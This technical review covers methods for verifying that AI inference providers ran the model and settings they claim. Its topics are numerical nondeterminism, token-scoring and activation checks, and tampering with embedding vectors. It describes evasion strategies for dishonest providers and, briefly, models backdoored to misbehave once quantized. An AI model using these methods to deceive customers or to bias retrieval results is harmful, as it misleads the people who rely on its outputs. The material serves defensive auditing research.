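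This result comes from one prompt on one model, but it would be hard to explain if the cores were finishing in a random order. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) likewise describes the differences between single and batched multiplications as small but consistent, although many analyses treat rounding error as independent random noise.

Cankaya's broader tests support the diagnosis and add an exception. Cankaya ran Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in several number formats on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using unmodified software without any special settings for determinism. Repeated runs were identical to the bit as long as five things stayed the same:

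- the GPU model
- the software versions, including the attention code
- the quantization format and its kernel
- the number of GPUs sharing each layer
- the batch size

Two A100s from different hosting companies, with different connections to the rest of the machine, also gave identical results.

The exception was a kernel that converts 4-bit weights back to a higher-precision format. Qwen3 8B, quantized with GPTQ, gave different results on repeated runs with this kernel but identical results with an alternative called Marlin. The first kernel's source code contains atomic additions. Kimi K2 Thinking also varied between runs, and Cankaya traced this to the same conversion step. A provider using such a kernel can't guarantee that it will be able to reproduce its own results.

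The lighthouse record in the previous section would therefore also need fields for the batch size and the number of GPUs sharing each layer. A server's batch size can change with every token, but recording it takes only one integer each time.

### How large the differences are

Yuan and colleagues measured how these conditions affect answers. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), GPU counts of two and four, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The models worked on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding, so any variation came from the configuration.

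The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. In BF16, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The paper's summary describes this as a variation of up to 9%, which can sound more dramatic than it is because the set has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation is less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

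Answer lengths varied more. For the same AIME problem, the standard deviation averaged about 9,190 tokens, with answers limited to 32,768. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the average was 211 tokens. Rounding has more chances to change a token in a long answer, and after the first change the model continues from a different text.

With more precise formats, the answers differed less often and later. On the 500-problem set, the reasoning model's answers differed between at least two configurations for 99.6% of problems in BF16 and 86% in FP16. For FP32, Yuan and colleagues give 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another. The answers first differed after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

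One of their examples shows how coarse BF16 is. In one run, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, both were at about 46.6%, and the model chose "have". A model computes probabilities from scores called logits, and the ratio of two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits. The ratio in the first run was 1.133, which is *e*^0.125, and 0.125 is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step in one logit would therefore be enough to turn a lead of about six percentage points into a tie.

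No single factor explains the variation. When Yuan and colleagues fixed one of GPU type, number of GPUs or batch size and varied the others, the standard deviation of the top token's probability on the 500-problem set stayed between 0.0031 and 0.0039 in BF16. It was about seven times smaller in FP16, roughly in line with FP16 being eight times more precise.

Accuracy figures don't measure how far apart the underlying numbers are, because many different numbers lead to the same token. Cankaya compared the numbers directly, giving every configuration the same tokens so that the texts couldn't diverge. He measured the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of two vectors.

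For Qwen2.5-7B in FP16 with a 1,134-token prompt, the hidden states from two versions of the A100 had a distance of 0, as did those from two versions of the H100 and the H200. The distance was 0.526 between an A100 and an H100, and 0.450 between an A100 and an L40S. Without the lengths of the vectors, these absolute distances show which GPUs agree but not how serious the disagreement is.

Cankaya attributes the non-zero distances to differences between chip architectures. The tensor cores can't be the whole explanation, since Khattak and Mikaitis found that those of the A100 and L40S behave identically on 16-bit inputs. The distance between the A100 and the A40 was 0.496, although both belong to the same generation. Kernel choice is a likely cause, because Cooper and colleagues found that an A100 and an L40S gave different results for every multiplication until both used the same kernel.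 If so, part of the apparent hardware difference comes from a software choice that a provider could record or change.

Cankaya also measured which wrong settings a verifier could detect using a different type of GPU from the provider's. The provider's run used one setting and the re-run used another, in most cases with the first on an A100 and the second on an H100. The table shows the distance between the two runs while the model reads a prompt, divided by the distance that changing the GPU alone causes.

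| Setting that differed | Distance relative to the change of GPU alone |
|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization method (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 |
| Attention code | 10.5 |
| Batch size | 1.08 |
| Kernel for the same 4-bit format | 0.99 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 |

A ratio near 1 means that the verifier can't distinguish the effect of the wrong setting from hardware differences. A verifier using a different type of GPU from the provider's could easily tell one 4-bit method from another but couldn't tell whether the provider had misreported the batch size. On the same type of GPU with the same software, an honest provider's results match the verifier's exactly, so even a small discrepancy would be evidence of a wrong setting. The tests covered only a few models, all on NVIDIA GPUs.

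### How a small difference grows

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over all the inputs in its row, so one different value in a layer can change every value in the next layer.

Zhu and colleagues divide the error at each layer into three parts: new rounding error, error from earlier layers, and error from the stored results for earlier tokens. They compared 16-bit runs of five models with an FP32 run on an H100, feeding both the same tokens. The total squared error grew exponentially with depth, although some layers contributed much more than others.

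A small error can grow as it passes through a model's layers. Most layers compute *x* + *f*(*x*), where *x* is the input and *f*(*x*) is a correction. If *f* multiplies a small error by at most *ρ*, the layer multiplies it by at most 1 + *ρ* (*Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, 2025). With *ρ* = 0.1, an error could grow up to 21-fold over 32 such layers and 446-fold over 64. Real errors often grow less, because they partly cancel or disappear in rounding.

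In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B by amounts near or below the smallest step that FP32 can represent. Most changes left the final vector bit-for-bit identical, but a few changed it abruptly. In a prompt they had adjusted so that two tokens were almost tied, the highest-scoring token differed between about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points on a very fine grid of input changes.

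The jumps they call chaotic were large only in proportion to the nudges, and the final vector never moved by more than 0.015 in their main tests. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, found that relative rounding errors were also small, staying within a small multiple of the format's precision in tests with up to 128 layers. This is consistent with the exponential growth that Zhu and colleagues found, because they measured absolute error, which can rise steeply while the values themselves grow.

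The final error depended much more on the number format than on the hardware, and was similar on the A100, the H100 and AMD's MI300X when the format was the same. In BF16, between 8% and 17% of answers to 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems differed from the FP32 reference, depending on the model. In FP16 the share was 4–6%, and in FP32 it was at most 0.01%. This suggests that a verifier can measure how much honest runs differ for each model and format, at least for models that run every input through the same layers. Image models run the network again at each denoising step, which gives a difference more chances to grow.

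### When rounding changes the path through the model

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and uses only the best few. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128. If the eighth-best expert scores 2.31 and the ninth 2.30, a rounding difference of 0.02 can swap them. The layer then uses different weights, which can change its output much more than the rounding difference would on its own.

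Near-ties like this are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.047–0.078 on the logit scale between the last chosen expert and the first rejected one in Qwen3-30B-A3B and the smaller OLMoE. The gap was below 0.1 in 62–79% of choices. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so for logits in that range, a typical choice could depend on about one rounding step.

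*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of experts changes. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for serving models, and then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training them. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer.

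Two programs running the same model with experts disagreed about the next token roughly twice as much as they did when running a model without experts. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was 0.0015 for the model with experts and 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without them. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the model with experts. When Ma and colleagues made the second program use the expert choices recorded in the first, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing accounted for nearly 90% of the gap between the two models.

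A verifier could use this idea by asking the provider to commit to its expert choices and then reusing them in the re-run, which should reduce the spread between honest runs. The verifier would also have to check that every choice was a close call in its own run. Otherwise a dishonest provider could send tokens to whichever experts suited it.

Routing in mixture-of-experts models magnifies numerical differences but doesn't create them. Cankaya ran Qwen3-30B-A3B and two other such models repeatedly with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, and under fixed conditions each model's outputs were bit-identical across runs.

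## How text is checked, and why other outputs need a different check

Rounding differences affect text less than other outputs, because a language model uses its numbers to choose from a fixed list of tokens. Two machines can compute slightly different scores for the tokens and still choose the same one. Checking a finished text also takes much less work than generating it.

### How a model picks a token

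At each position, a language model computes a logit (a score) for every token in its vocabulary. Always taking the highest logit tends to give repetitive text, so most services add some randomness. Many programs for serving models, including vLLM, do this with the Gumbel-max method. A pseudorandom generator, started from the seed, produces a number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token *i*. The program converts it into noise,

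*g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ),

and picks the token with the largest total

ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. At *T* = 0 the noise disappears, which leaves greedy decoding. At *T* = 1, the method picks each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it, a guarantee that *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking text, uses to hide a mark without distorting the output. Before adding the noise, programs often remove unlikely tokens, for instance all but the 50 with the highest logits.

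The seed fixes the noise, so two runs with the same seed and settings can differ only through their logits. Suppose a model has to continue "The lighthouse stood on the" at temperature 1, and only three tokens are in play:

| Token | Noise | Provider's logit | Provider's total | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cliff | −0.19 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| rock | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 1.49 | 2.16 |
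| shore | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The model gives "cliff" a probability of about 55%, but the noise for this seed favours "rock", so the provider returns "rock". The verifier's GPU rounds differently, so its logits differ from the provider's by 0.01 or 0.02, but "rock" still wins by a wide margin.

### Scoring a whole text in one pass

The provider must generate tokens one at a time, since each depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can feed the prompt and the answer into the model together and get the logits for every position in a single pass. The logits at each position depend only on earlier tokens, so they match the provider's apart from rounding.

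Checking text is much faster than generating it, because a GPU that produces one token at a time spends most of its time moving data from memory. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times, while *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 100 times. The higher figure probably applies to a provider that handles one request at a time, since a busy server already shares each load of the weights across a batch of requests.

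The single pass also prevents one difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. If rounding changes the verifier's choice from "rock" to "cliff", an ordinary re-run continues from "cliff" and soon produces a different text. In the single pass, the next position still follows "rock", so the verifier evaluates every choice in the same context the provider's model had.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a score called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". Let *t** be the token the provider claims and *t̂* the token with the highest total in the verifier's own calculation. The score for that position is

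δ = (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T* · *g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t**] + *T* · *g*[*t**]),

with all the logits taken from the verifier's run. If the two tokens are the same, the score is 0. Otherwise, it measures how far the claimed token fell short. In the lighthouse example, "rock" scores 0, "cliff" would score 2.16 − 1.83 = 0.33, and "shore" would score 1.28.

An honest provider gets a score above 0 only when two tokens nearly tie. If "rock" had led "cliff" by 0.02 on the provider's machine, the same rounding differences would have put "cliff" ahead by 0.01 on the verifier's, giving a score of 0.01. The verifier caps each score so that one outlying token can't dominate the average, averages the capped scores over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

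Karvonen and colleagues tested the score on three models, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The verifier used vLLM in BF16 on an H200 GPU. Honest providers ran the same model on A100s or H200s, on one GPU or four, and in one case with Hugging Face software instead of vLLM. Each incorrect run changed one thing, such as the number format, the temperature or the seed.

The paper's headline result is that over 98% of tokens match exactly between provider and verifier. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, about 99% matched in every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the match rate fell to 97% on a single A100 and 95% with the Hugging Face software.

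A high match rate is weak evidence. When the provider quantized the model to 4 bits, 92–93% of tokens still matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% matched, because many tokens are so likely that the noise rarely changes them. A verifier therefore needs to check a fair number of tokens to detect a wrong setup. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B as AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the wrong setup scores higher than one from the correct setup. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the "8-bit cache" column, the cache is the stored results for earlier tokens.

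| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The claim that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens is based on figures like these. It is slightly too strong for a verifier that must keep false alarms rare. With false rejections limited to 1%, the equivalent figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at about 1,000 tokens. Under the same limit, the small temperature change is undetectable even with 10,000 tokens.

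This is largely because of the mixed hardware. With this model, a correct run on an A100 had an average score of 0.02, the same as a run on an H200 with an 8-bit cache. The correct run with the Hugging Face software averaged 0.06, higher than the 4-bit model's 0.05. These averages leave out tokens that the verifier's filters removed. Karvonen and colleagues decided that the Hugging Face differences were too large to count as noise and excluded those runs from their main honest group. The choice of honest group determines which providers pass, and they acknowledge that another user might choose differently.

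When the provider and verifier used the same type and number of GPUs and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes. Combining the scores differently can also help. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average failed to detect one version of the simulated sampling bug, in which the model occasionally chose at random between the top two tokens. Counting only the highest 0.01% of scores revealed the bug with 10,000 tokens.

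*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* describes a related problem with the choice of reference. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once someone quantizes it. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged both honest and tampered 4-bit copies. After the researchers calibrated it on honest 4-bit copies, it flagged every tampered model and no honest one in tests on three small models. A high score suggests that the provider's setup differs from the reference, which can happen without cheating.

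### Checking providers with and without their help

Greedy decoding has no noise to reproduce, so a customer can check any provider of a public model without the provider's cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues scored about 500,000 output tokens from each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's score fell between those of the researchers' own BF16 copy and a copy with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its score was close to that of one. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference.

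A dishonest provider could run the proper model only for greedy requests and a cheaper one for the rest. To check ordinary requests, the customer must be able to set the seed and know exactly how the provider's program samples. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a verifier with the seed can then check any logged request.

Speculative decoding makes text harder to check. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together, which can double or triple the speed. In the standard version, the program makes additional random decisions about which draft tokens to keep, so the formula above no longer determines the token. Karvonen and colleagues propose recording how the program arrived at each token but haven't tested this. Song excludes the standard version and permits a stricter one, in which the provider keeps a draft token only if the committed rule would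 pick it. Even then, Song doesn't promise the same text as ordinary decoding, because two runs that both follow the rules can choose differently near a tie.

### Comparing values from inside the model

A token carries little information about the numbers used to compute it. A provider can give the verifier more information by also sending some of the model's internal values. Ong and colleagues do this in TOPLOC with the last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits.

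After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden state, because large values are less sensitive to rounding. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents (which set each number's rough size) matched exactly for 99.5% of the top 128 values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

TOPLOC encodes the values and their positions in a polynomial, which takes less space than sending both directly. For example, if the two largest values were 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5, the line *y* = 2*x* + 3 would pass through both points, and the coefficients 2 and 3 would be enough to recover them. With 128 points, the provider sends 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The encoding avoids rounding by keeping only the remainders after division by a whole number, which the provider specifies in another two bytes. The total is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with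 262 KB for their full hidden states.

The verifier computes the hidden states in one pass, finds its own 128 largest values, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It counts how many exponents differ and, where they agree, compares the remaining digits. The output fails if too many exponents differ or if the mean or median difference in the digits is too large. For BF16, the limits were a mean of 10 and a median of 8 units in the last place. Honest runs across A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs never exceeded a mean of 6.3 or a median of 4.

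In tests with four candidate models, TOPLOC accepted every correct run and rejected every run that used the wrong model. It also detected three hidden prompts, including an instruction to always praise tacos, and BF16 runs passed off as FP32. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and BF16 runs, and suspect that telling them apart reliably may require the same device and attention code.

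Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the hidden state in another way. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*, which turns a vector *a* of 4,096 or more numbers into a short one, often with 2, 8 or 32. The provider sends *Pa*, the verifier computes *Pâ* from its own hidden state *â*, and the score is the distance between them:

*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖.

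This works because random projections of this kind approximately preserve the distances between vectors, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A difference spread over thousands of entries therefore still shows up in a few numbers.

Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997, and 16 tokens were enough for the 8-bit cache. It needs more bytes per token when the two sides use different GPUs. To detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, it needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes per token to reach the same AUC in these two cases.

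### Text that the model processed but didn't choose

Checks on internal values alone can't establish that the model produced the text. In the Activation-DiFR tests, a wrong seed or temperature was almost undetectable when false rejections were limited to 1%, because the check doesn't cover how the program picked each token.

A provider can exploit this to save money by generating the answer with a small model and running the large one only once, over the finished text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. If one pass over a finished text has three to five times the throughput of generation, as Karvonen and colleagues' figures suggest, the provider pays only a fifth to a third of the normal cost, plus the cost of the small model. That would contradict their argument that such a provider gains nothing because it still has to run the correct model.

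*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) proposes a method from the company Inference.net. With each token, the provider sends the probabilities of the most likely candidates, and the verifier recomputes them at ten random positions in the answer. Honest runs of Llama 3.2 3B on two types of GPU passed easily, while an 8-bit copy and a 1-billion-parameter model failed. However, the method only catches a provider that reports the substitute model's probabilities. A provider can generate the text with the substitute, then run the original model over it and report the correct probabilities, so LOGIC has the same gap as TOPLOC.

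The solution is to check the token choices as well. Token-DiFR does this using the shared seed, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Activation-DiFR. In *VeriLLM*, verifiers compute the next token from their own hidden states and compare it with the provider's. This detected more than 99.8% of forged outputs in the paper's tests, but the tokens must match exactly, so an honest provider could fail when two tokens are nearly tied.

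VeriLLM claims that verifying text takes about 1% of the work of generating it, because verification needs only a single pass. In its timings for a 7-billion-parameter model, verification took nearly 4% of the generation time. Generating 128 tokens from a 512-token prompt took 1,278 milliseconds, the verifiers' pass took 33, and recording the result on the blockchain took 15. Several verifiers work in parallel, so the total computation is greater than the elapsed time suggests, but it is still small compared with repeating the whole job.

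### Tests that need no shared seed

If the provider doesn't let customers set the seed, customers can still test whether its answers look statistically like the right model's. The simplest measure is cross-entropy, which is low when the reference model assigns high probability to the provider's tokens and high when it doesn't. Quantization tends to raise it, but so does a higher temperature. Karvonen and colleagues show that a provider could exploit this by running a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, chosen so that the average cross-entropy matches the right model's. Detection by cross-entropy then fell to nearly chance level, while Token-DiFR still worked.

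*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer from a service with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. The customer sends a prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy perhaps 100 times, then scores each answer by how highly the trusted model ranks its tokens. If the service's answer scores higher than 63 of the 100, its rank is 0.63. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the right model, and clustering suggests that it runs something different.

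This test works with ordinary questions, so a provider can't easily recognize it and switch to the proper model. It beat two earlier tests when the provider used a 4-bit model for only some requests. However, it needs many runs of the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues also say it can't reliably detect 8-bit quantization, which Token-DiFR can detect within a few thousand tokens.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a less demanding test based on the distribution of one-token answers. It requires access to a deployment the customer trusts, but not the model's weights, and an audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens. One possible opponent the paper lists is a provider that recognizes published test prompts and sends them to the genuine model.

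These tests can't verify a particular answer, because many answers are statistically plausible for the same prompt. When the seed is known, most positions have only one likely token.

### Why vectors and images need a distance

Choosing a token usually removes small numerical differences, as rounding does. In the lighthouse example, the verifier's logits all differed from the provider's, but the output was the same. Such differences affect the output only when two tokens nearly tie, and then they can change all the text that follows.

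At a 99% match rate, a 500-token answer contains about five such positions. If they occur independently, an ordinary re-run reproduces the whole answer with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Scoring the same answer in a single pass gives about 495 zeros and five scores above zero, most of them small. Text is therefore easy to check position by position, even though a re-run usually doesn't reproduce the complete answer exactly.

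An embedding has no such step to remove the noise. The model returns the numbers themselves, so any rounding difference remains in the output. If each entry in a 1,024-entry vector independently had a 99% chance of matching exactly, the chance of a complete match would be only about 0.003%. The verifier therefore has to measure the distance between the two vectors and decide how much to allow.

A finished picture is an intermediate case, because saving it usually rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. If rounding differences shifted every value by a thousandth of a level, about one in a thousand would round to a different level. But a 1,024 by 1,024 picture has 3.1 million values, so about 3,100 would change, and the digests would differ.

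The difference between two output numbers is a sensible measure of error for images, where brightness levels 128 and 129 look almost the same, but not for text, where tokens 128 and 129 may be unrelated words. For text, the useful measure is the distance between the totals from which the program chooses, which the verifier can compute itself from the finished text.

The work needed to check an output also varies by type. A verifier can score 500 tokens in one pass because the text contains every intermediate choice. A finished picture doesn't contain the latents from the steps that produced it, so the verifier has to repeat the steps one after another unless the provider has committed to some of those latents. An embedding model normally runs only once per input, so checking its output takes about as much computation as producing it.

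### Pictures and sound made of tokens

Some models produce pictures as tokens, so a verifier can check part or all of the output like text. The clearest case is a model that writes a drawing in SVG, a text format that describes shapes. *Sightline* (2026) compared several faster decoding methods for such models with ordinary decoding. In FP32, it found no mismatch in 1,101 checks covering about a million tokens. These checks compared decoding methods rather than different machines, but they suggest that rounding rarely changes a drawing's tokens when the arithmetic is precise.

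A model can generate an image as a sequence of codes, much as it generates words. An image tokenizer divides the possible latents into regions and gives each region a code, and a decoder turns the generated codes into pixels. Audio models can work the same way. A verifier could in principle score the codes with Token-DiFR, although Karvonen and colleagues tested it only on text. The decoder's output is continuous, so checking the pixels or sound still requires measuring the distance between two outputs.

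The verifier can't safely recover the codes from the finished file. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) explains that a latent pushed across the boundary between two regions gets a different code, and compressing or slightly altering a picture could push it across. A provider should therefore commit to the codes as well as the picture. The verifier can then score the codes in one pass, decode them itself, and compare the result with the committed picture.

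## Checking output vectors

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A search engine can use this to find relevant documents that share no words with the query. The operator embeds every document once and stores the vectors in an index. The engine embeds each query with the same model and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Many chatbots also search this way and put the passages they find into the language model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

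A small error in a vector only matters in a search if it changes which documents come first. That depends on the size of the error and on the other documents in the index.

### Angles and distances

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

Here *a* · *b*, the dot product, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Euclidean distance, ‖*a* − *b*‖, also depends on the vectors' lengths. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 but a Euclidean distance of 1.

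The two measures always agree on which vector is nearer if all the vectors have length 1, because then

‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* recommends cosine similarity and states that the company's embeddings all have length 1. For vectors of length 1, a verifier can set the tolerance as either a cosine similarity or a Euclidean distance. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.999 is equivalent to a maximum distance of about 0.045.

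Comparing angles isn't always enough for vectors whose length isn't 1. Some search engines rank by the dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors, according to Google's *measuring similarity*. A provider could double a document's score for every query by doubling the length of its vector, without changing the angle. The verifier would have to check the length too, or rescale every vector to length 1.

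Cosines close to 1 make differences look smaller than they are. For small angles in radians, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so each extra 9 in the cosine shrinks the angle only about threefold. A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of 2.56°, and 0.99999 to 0.26°.

### How closely a re-run reproduces an embedding

Embeddings usually repeat exactly on one machine with fixed settings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three embedding models five times in each of eight configurations (four number formats, each with the software's determinism settings on and off). Each model produced identical vectors in all five runs of a configuration, and the determinism settings did not change the output.

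Changing the number format changed the vectors. For the model BGE, the distance from the FP32 result was 0.0004 in TF32, 0.0006 in FP16 and 0.006 in BF16. If the vectors have length 1, the BF16 distance corresponds to an angle of about 0.36°.

Different processors also give different vectors. In *Valori*, Gudur (2025) embedded five sentences with the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on a Windows PC with an x86 processor and on a MacBook with an ARM processor. The paper prints the first five numbers of one vector, and all five differ between the machines, by between 0.00000003 and 0.00000013. The first number differs by 4 FP32 steps and the fifth by 558, mainly because the steps are much finer for small numbers.

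Two other groups got similar figures for MiniLM. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) reports a change of about 10^−7 when the model ran on a GPU instead of a CPU. That was enough to change the prompts later in the pipeline, so the researchers ran the embedding step on only one type of processor. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, found that vector entries differed by at most 1.9 × 10^−7 between an x86 desktop and a Raspberry Pi, a small ARM computer.

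In the largest test across GPUs, Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, embedded 337 documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The vectors were identical on repeated runs, on different days and on a second machine with the same GPU model. On an H100, the vectors of all 337 documents differed from these in their low bits. A second H100 reproduced the first one's results exactly.

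The pipeline used the vectors to select six passages for each of 776 assessment items, and switching to the H100 changed the selection for 126 items. The embeddings may not have caused all of these changes, because the software that reads scanned pages also produced different text for 10 documents. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results.

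Batch size affects embeddings as well as generated text. When Suzuki used an ordinary serving program without batch invariance, two runs that each processed several texts at once produced the same vectors for only 3 of the 337 documents. The pipeline avoids this by embedding one text at a time.

Hosted services may vary more. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a user reports that when they sent the same title to text-embedding-3-small twice, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.968 about a quarter of the time. That is an angle of 14.5°, far more than rounding normally causes. Another user made 100 calls with a different text and saw only tiny changes. These reports are anecdotal, and nobody outside OpenAI can re-run the model to find the cause because it is closed.

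With open models, a verifier can set a tolerance narrow enough to catch a provider that saves money by running a lower-precision copy. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared MiniLM's FP32 vectors with vectors from an 8-bit version and found a median cosine similarity of 0.956, an angle of about 17°. The x86 and ARM vectors were at most about 0.0002° apart, since each has 384 entries and no entry differed by more than 1.9 × 10^−7. A tolerance almost anywhere between these two angles would catch the 8-bit copy without rejecting correct FP32 runs.

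### The margin law

A provider that wants to influence the search results is harder to stop, because it can run the right model and then change a few vectors while staying within the tolerance.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study how to check output vectors for devices that work offline. Such a device receives its documents in signed packages, which usually include the vectors because computing them on a small device is slow. A Raspberry Pi took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages with the larger model, BGE-M3. The signature shows who published the package, but not that the vectors were computed from the texts. A dishonest publisher, or an insider with the signing key, could send harmless texts with vectors chosen to make the wrong document rank first.

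Suppose the correct document is nearest to a query, at angle θ_g, and the runner-up is at the larger angle θ_c. The correct document's lead, or margin, is

*m* = θ_c − θ_g.

The verifier recomputes each vector and accepts the provider's version if the cosine between the two is at least τ. This lets the provider turn any vector by up to α = arccos τ. The provider does best by turning the runner-up straight towards the query, which reduces the angle between them from θ_c to θ_c − α, or to zero if α is larger than θ_c. No other permitted change brings the runner-up closer, just as someone 10 km from a town can't get nearer than 7 km by walking 3 km.

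The runner-up overtakes the correct document if θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as

*m* < arccos τ.

Under the margin law, a provider can move the runner-up into first place only if the tolerance lets it turn the runner-up's vector by more than the correct document's lead. For example, if the correct document is 40° from the query and the runner-up is 42° from it, the lead is 2°. A cosine similarity tolerance of τ = 0.999 lets the provider turn the runner-up by up to 2.56°, which brings it to 39.44° and puts it first. If the runner-up had started at 43°, it would have reached only 40.44° and stayed second.

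The share of queries open to this attack is the share with a lead smaller than arccos τ. An operator can calculate it from correct vectors and a log of typical queries, without running the attack. On a set of 300 questions, the calculation matched simulated attacks exactly at every tolerance.

The law assumes that the provider knows the exact query and chooses the vectors, but can't tamper with the verifier's model, settings or software. If the provider can also turn the correct document's vector away from the query, a lead of up to 2α is unsafe, which is 5.1° in the example. The published figures don't account for this, so they understate the risk if the provider can do it.

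In other ways, the figures can overstate the problem. They cover only queries for which the correct document originally ranks first. They also count each query separately, though a single tampered index might not cause all the displacements at once. The document that moves up is whichever one was already closest, and it may be harmless or even a copy of the correct one.

### How many queries a tolerance exposes

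Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied the law to SQuAD 2.0, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The last two columns are for a provider that knows the passage and other questions about it, but not the wording of the query.

| Lowest accepted cosine | Angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
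| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

Even a tolerance of 0.999 exposes about a quarter of the BGE-M3 queries for which the correct passage came first. Those queries were 78% of the answerable questions, so the tolerance exposes about 19% of all answerable questions.

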